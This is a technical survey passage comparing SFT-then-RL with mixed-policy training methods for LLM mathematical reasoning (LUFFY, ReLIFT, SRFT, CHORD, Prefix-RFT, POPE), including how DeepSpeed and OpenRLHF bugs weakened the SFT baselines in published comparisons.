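A developer can also put expert solutions into RL itself, so that the model imitates and explores in the same stage. Bansal and colleagues do this by averaging SFT and RL updates. Researchers have proposed many other ways, called mixed-policy methods, and several reported better results than SFT-then-RL. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software bugs had weakened the SFT models in some of these comparisons. With the bugs fixed, SFT-then-RL did better on mathematics than all five methods they examined.

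### An expert answer inside the group

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all of its answers are wrong. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. The model writes seven answers to a problem, and a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 becomes the eighth. LUFFY then computes advantages for all eight as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

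If the model's seven answers all fail, R1's solution has an advantage of +0.875. If four of the seven succeed, R1's solution has an advantage of +0.375, the same as each of the model's correct answers. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't imitate R1's solution. R1's influence on each problem therefore fades as the model learns to solve it.

RL usually corrects for text from another source by dividing the model's probability for each token by the source's probability. In the first version of LUFFY, Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, which leaves only the model's probability $p$. The gradient on an expert token's logit is then $p(1-p)$ times the advantage. DFT's gradient has the same $p(1-p)$ factor, and as with DFT, the model became sharper and learned few unfamiliar tokens. Its entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary RL, and its test scores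 rose quickly at first but ended up level with ordinary RL's.

The final version of LUFFY replaces $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reran LUFFY as a baseline, chose the same value after also trying 0.01 and 0.2. For a token with a probability of 0.1, this raises the push from 0.09 to 0.23. For one with a probability of 0.9, it lowers the push from 0.09 to 0.01. With this change, entropy stayed higher than in ordinary RL and scores kept improving.

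On a set of hard problems, ordinary RL on Llama-3.1-8B ended with a reward of zero, while LUFFY's reward rose steadily. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 on six mathematics tests for LUFFY, 48.2 for SFT-then-RL and 45.5 for pure RL. On three tests of science and general knowledge, LUFFY averaged 57.8, SFT-then-RL 44.8 and pure RL 57.3. They attributed SFT-then-RL's low score there to "superficial and rigid imitation". However, their SFT stage did not work properly, so the result is not strong evidence against SFT before RL.

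### Imitating only what the model can't solve

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, first compared SFT and RL on questions of different difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps with each method. RL did better on questions the original model had solved in at least three of eight attempts, and SFT did better on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail some questions it could solve before.

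Their method, ReLIFT, therefore uses SFT only on questions where RL has nothing to reinforce. If all the model's answers to a question are wrong, ReLIFT stores the question with a correct solution from R1. Once it has stored enough questions to fill a batch, it runs one SFT step on them, with a small entropy bonus, and then returns to RL. SFT steps become rarer as the model improves.

Both the timing of SFT and the choice of questions mattered. Training collapsed when Ma and colleagues ran an SFT step after every RL step. Using SFT at fixed intervals, or on questions the model could already solve, lowered accuracy. ReLIFT used 8,640 of about 46,000 available expert solutions and averaged 52.6 on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, compared with 50.7 and 50.8 for two versions of SFT-then-RL.

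HPT, another method that Limozin and colleagues examined, switches to SFT immediately if all the model's attempts at a question fail, and uses GRPO otherwise. In its developers' experiments, plain SFT taught expert solutions at least as well as off-policy RL did.

### Both losses at once

The simplest mixture adds the SFT loss to the RL loss in every step, but its results are inconsistent. Yan and colleagues found that it scored 5.4 points below pure RL on mathematics, while Ma and colleagues found that it scored 1.7 points above pure RL on their tests. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, tried to balance the losses using the model's entropy $H$. SRFT trains on expert solutions with SFT and also includes them in the RL group, as LUFFY does. It multiplies the SFT loss by $w_{\text{SFT}}$ and the loss on the model's own correct answers by $w_{\text{RL}}$:

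$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

At an entropy of 0.1, the weight on imitation is 0.45 and the weight on the model's own successes is 0.11. At an entropy of 1, they are 0.18 and 0.27. A more uncertain model therefore imitates less and puts more weight on its own successes.

SRFT averaged 59.1 on five mathematics tests. Fixing $w_{\text{SFT}}$ at 1 lowered this to 55.1, and fixing $w_{\text{RL}}$ at 1 lowered it to 56.2. These results don't show that the weights need to follow entropy. A weight of 1 is much larger than the values SRFT normally uses, and a small constant weight might work just as well.

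Fu and colleagues also found signs that RL reverses part of SFT. They compared the models' token probabilities and found that SFT had moved the model far from its base, and that RL then brought it to a better-scoring position closer to the base. When RL began after 350 steps of SFT, the model's scores also dropped briefly. The drop is closer to a separate phase of undoing SFT than anything in the card-game experiments. But the model could instead have been forgetting useful things it had learned from SFT, which is one of the explanations Fu and colleagues give.

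Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, describe how imitation can first disrupt a model and later overfit it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions and tracked its accuracy on MATH-500 through three phases:

- **Shift:** Accuracy fell for the first few epochs, as R1's style displaced the model's own.
- **Readaptation:** The model got used to the new style, and its accuracy rose above the starting level.
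- **Overfitting:** Accuracy slipped a little, and the answers became less varied.

RL starts from a disrupted model if the developer switches to it during the first phase, and from a narrower one if the switch comes in the last phase. This pattern comes from a single model that already had a settled style, so a base model may not go through the same phases.

Their method, CHORD, replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one:

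$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Ordinary SFT-then-RL switches $\mu$ from 1 to 0, whereas CHORD starts with a large $\mu$ and lowers it during training. Lowering $\mu$ alone didn't prevent the early drop in reward, and the model still took on R1's long-winded style. Zhang and colleagues therefore also multiply each expert token's loss by $p(1-p)$, which is small when the model gives the token a probability $p$ near 0 or 1.

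The table compares how strongly each method pushes up an expert token's logit. It leaves out the advantage and $\mu$, and assumes that CHORD treats its weight as a constant.

| Probability of the expert's token | Ordinary SFT | LUFFY, first version | LUFFY, final version | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
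| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LUFFY's final version trains the model on unfamiliar tokens about eight times as strongly as CHORD does. CHORD better preserves the model's existing behavior, but it would be slow to teach a fact or method that the model almost never produces.

### Expert openings

A developer can give the model only the beginning of an expert solution and let it write the rest. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, Prefix-RFT, in which one answer in each group starts this way. The expert opening gets the same reward as the finished answer. If the model reaches a wrong answer from it while other attempts succeed, the update makes the opening less likely. LUFFY's updates never make an expert solution less likely in this way, because its expert solutions are always correct.

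Early in training, the openings cover most of the solution, so the model mainly imitates the expert. Many later openings are much shorter. Prefix-RFT also trains on only the tokens in the opening that the model is most uncertain about, because gradients from the expert's unfamiliar text would otherwise outweigh those from RL. Huang and colleagues reported an average of 51.8 on the same six mathematics tests that Yan and colleagues used.

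In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) put the opening of an expert solution in the prompt and ask the model to continue from it, so RL never trains the model to imitate the opening. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each one, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts for these problems included an opening and half didn't.

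| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| RL | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| RL with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on openings with the model's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the scores in the last two rows are from before or after RL. In a separate experiment, RL did follow SFT on solutions that combined the openings with the model's own endings. Entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved fewer hard problems than with POPE. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary RL made entropy grow out of control without making more problems solvable.

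POPE helped most when the training data also contained many easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added to 256 hard ones, ordinary RL reached a pass@1 of 2.2% on the hard problems, while POPE reached 14.0%. RL tends to keep improving the model on problems it can already solve, which hinders its progress on the others.

To explain why practice with an opening also helps when the opening is missing, Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often goes back over the opening's ideas while it works, and so learns to succeed from points it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. It then did better with openings but worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

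### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller parts to save memory, then adds up the gradients from all the parts before updating the model. Limozin and colleagues found a bug in how DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, does this. When the optimiser ran on the computer's main processor instead of its graphics processors, it received only the gradients from the first part, and training continued with no error message. If the software split 64 examples into eight equal parts, the model would learn from only eight of them.

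The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. It can affect OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory, three training frameworks that use the library.

The other bug is in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. SFT should average over all the answer tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged each part of the batch separately and then averaged the results. If one part has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1. OpenRLHF would have computed 1.5, because it gave each token in the shorter part nine times as much weight as each token in the longer part.

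Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro before any RL.

| Software used for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with the loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with the optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | 54.0 |
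| verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The repaired software closely matches verl, which is good evidence that the fixes are right. DeepSpeed's maintainers have also accepted the optimiser fix.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimiser bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. Yan and colleagues used the affected settings in OpenRLHF. Huang and colleagues report the same SFT and SFT-then-RL scores as Yan and colleagues, so the same faulty baseline appears in both papers. Ma and colleagues used Llama-Factory but haven't released their settings, and HPT's developers didn't describe their SFT setup. For these two methods, the bug is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the weak SFT baselines.

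SRFT had a different problem. Fu and colleagues ran SFT with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that the other papers used. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with Fu and colleagues' settings and 53.8 with the other papers' settings.

The bugs may not account for the whole difference. Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores average 44.4 on the tests in the table, about four points below Limozin and colleagues' run with both bugs, so something else in the training or testing probably differed too.

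### SFT-then-RL after the corrections

Limozin and colleagues then ran the full SFT-then-RL recipe with working software. They trained for three epochs on 46,000 of R1's solutions, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. In the table, the SFT and SFT-then-RL scores are averages of three runs. The scores for ReLIFT, and for LUFFY on Llama, come from their own reruns, and the remaining scores come from the original papers.

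| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
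| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

On mathematics, SFT-then-RL beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 with Llama. On Llama, even SFT alone beat HPT by 12.4 points. Llama had seen less mathematics in pretraining, so it had more to learn from R1 before RL could help. After SFT, RL began with a training reward of about 60%, while the rewards for LUFFY and ReLIFT never rose above 30%.

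Part of the 22-point gap on Llama may come from the prompts, since the scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT were measured with a simpler prompt. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because LUFFY and ReLIFT also did badly in the reruns. On Qwen, LUFFY scored 46.3 in the rerun, below its published 50.1, but SFT-then-RL beats both scores.

On the three other tests, which bear on the claim about rigidity, Yan and colleagues had reported 44.8 for SFT-then-RL, far below their 57.3 for pure RL. The corrected SFT-then-RL score is 59.9, so the apparent damage to general skills came largely from a badly trained baseline. SRFT still leads on these tests, at 62.5.

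Limozin and colleagues also found that entropy stayed roughly constant in both models during RL after SFT. Yan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had presented their methods' higher entropy as an advantage, but here RL added 4.8 points to the Qwen model's mathematics score and 9.8 to Llama's without that higher entropy. Both models still learned well from reward, so three epochs of SFT hadn't made them rigid. The result is also a counterexample to the idea that RL must lower a model's entropy to improve it.

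The 50-step run shows that the advantage doesn't depend on extra computation. Limozin and colleagues raised the RL learning rate fivefold and stopped after a tenth of the usual steps. They estimate that the whole run, including SFT, took about 55% of LUFFY's computation and 41% of ReLIFT's. At the same answer length, the full 500-step recipe would take roughly twice as much computation as LUFFY, for only 1.4 more points on mathematics than the short run.

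### What the corrected comparison leaves open

Limozin and colleagues refute the claims that these methods beat SFT-then-RL on mathematics, where the reported margins were about two to five points. They didn't test whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model that has already had good SFT. They also gave SFT all 46,000 expert solutions, so ReLIFT could still be useful to a developer who has only a few thousand.

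They also didn't train a model with pure RL. Yan and colleagues' pure-RL model scored 45.5 on the same problems, far below 57.0, but the two papers used different RL settings. SFT also gave the model R1's solutions, which pure RL doesn't use. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how pure RL would do on a stronger base model, or where no good teacher exists.

Three epochs is an ordinary amount of SFT, so the results don't conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that 32 epochs harmed later RL. Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Results could differ for programming, agent tasks or larger models.

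They list CHORD among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking, but they didn't test it. POPE's comparison with SFT also needs some caution, because Qu and colleagues ran SFT in TRL, which the DeepSpeed bug can affect, and don't say whether they used the optimiser setting that triggers it.

POPE's result is compatible with the corrected comparison even if its SFT baseline was sound. POPE's model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could already reason at length, and the human solutions were written in a very different style from its own. The models in the corrected comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were much weaker at mathematics, and R1's solutions gave them examples of the long reasoning that RL would later reward.
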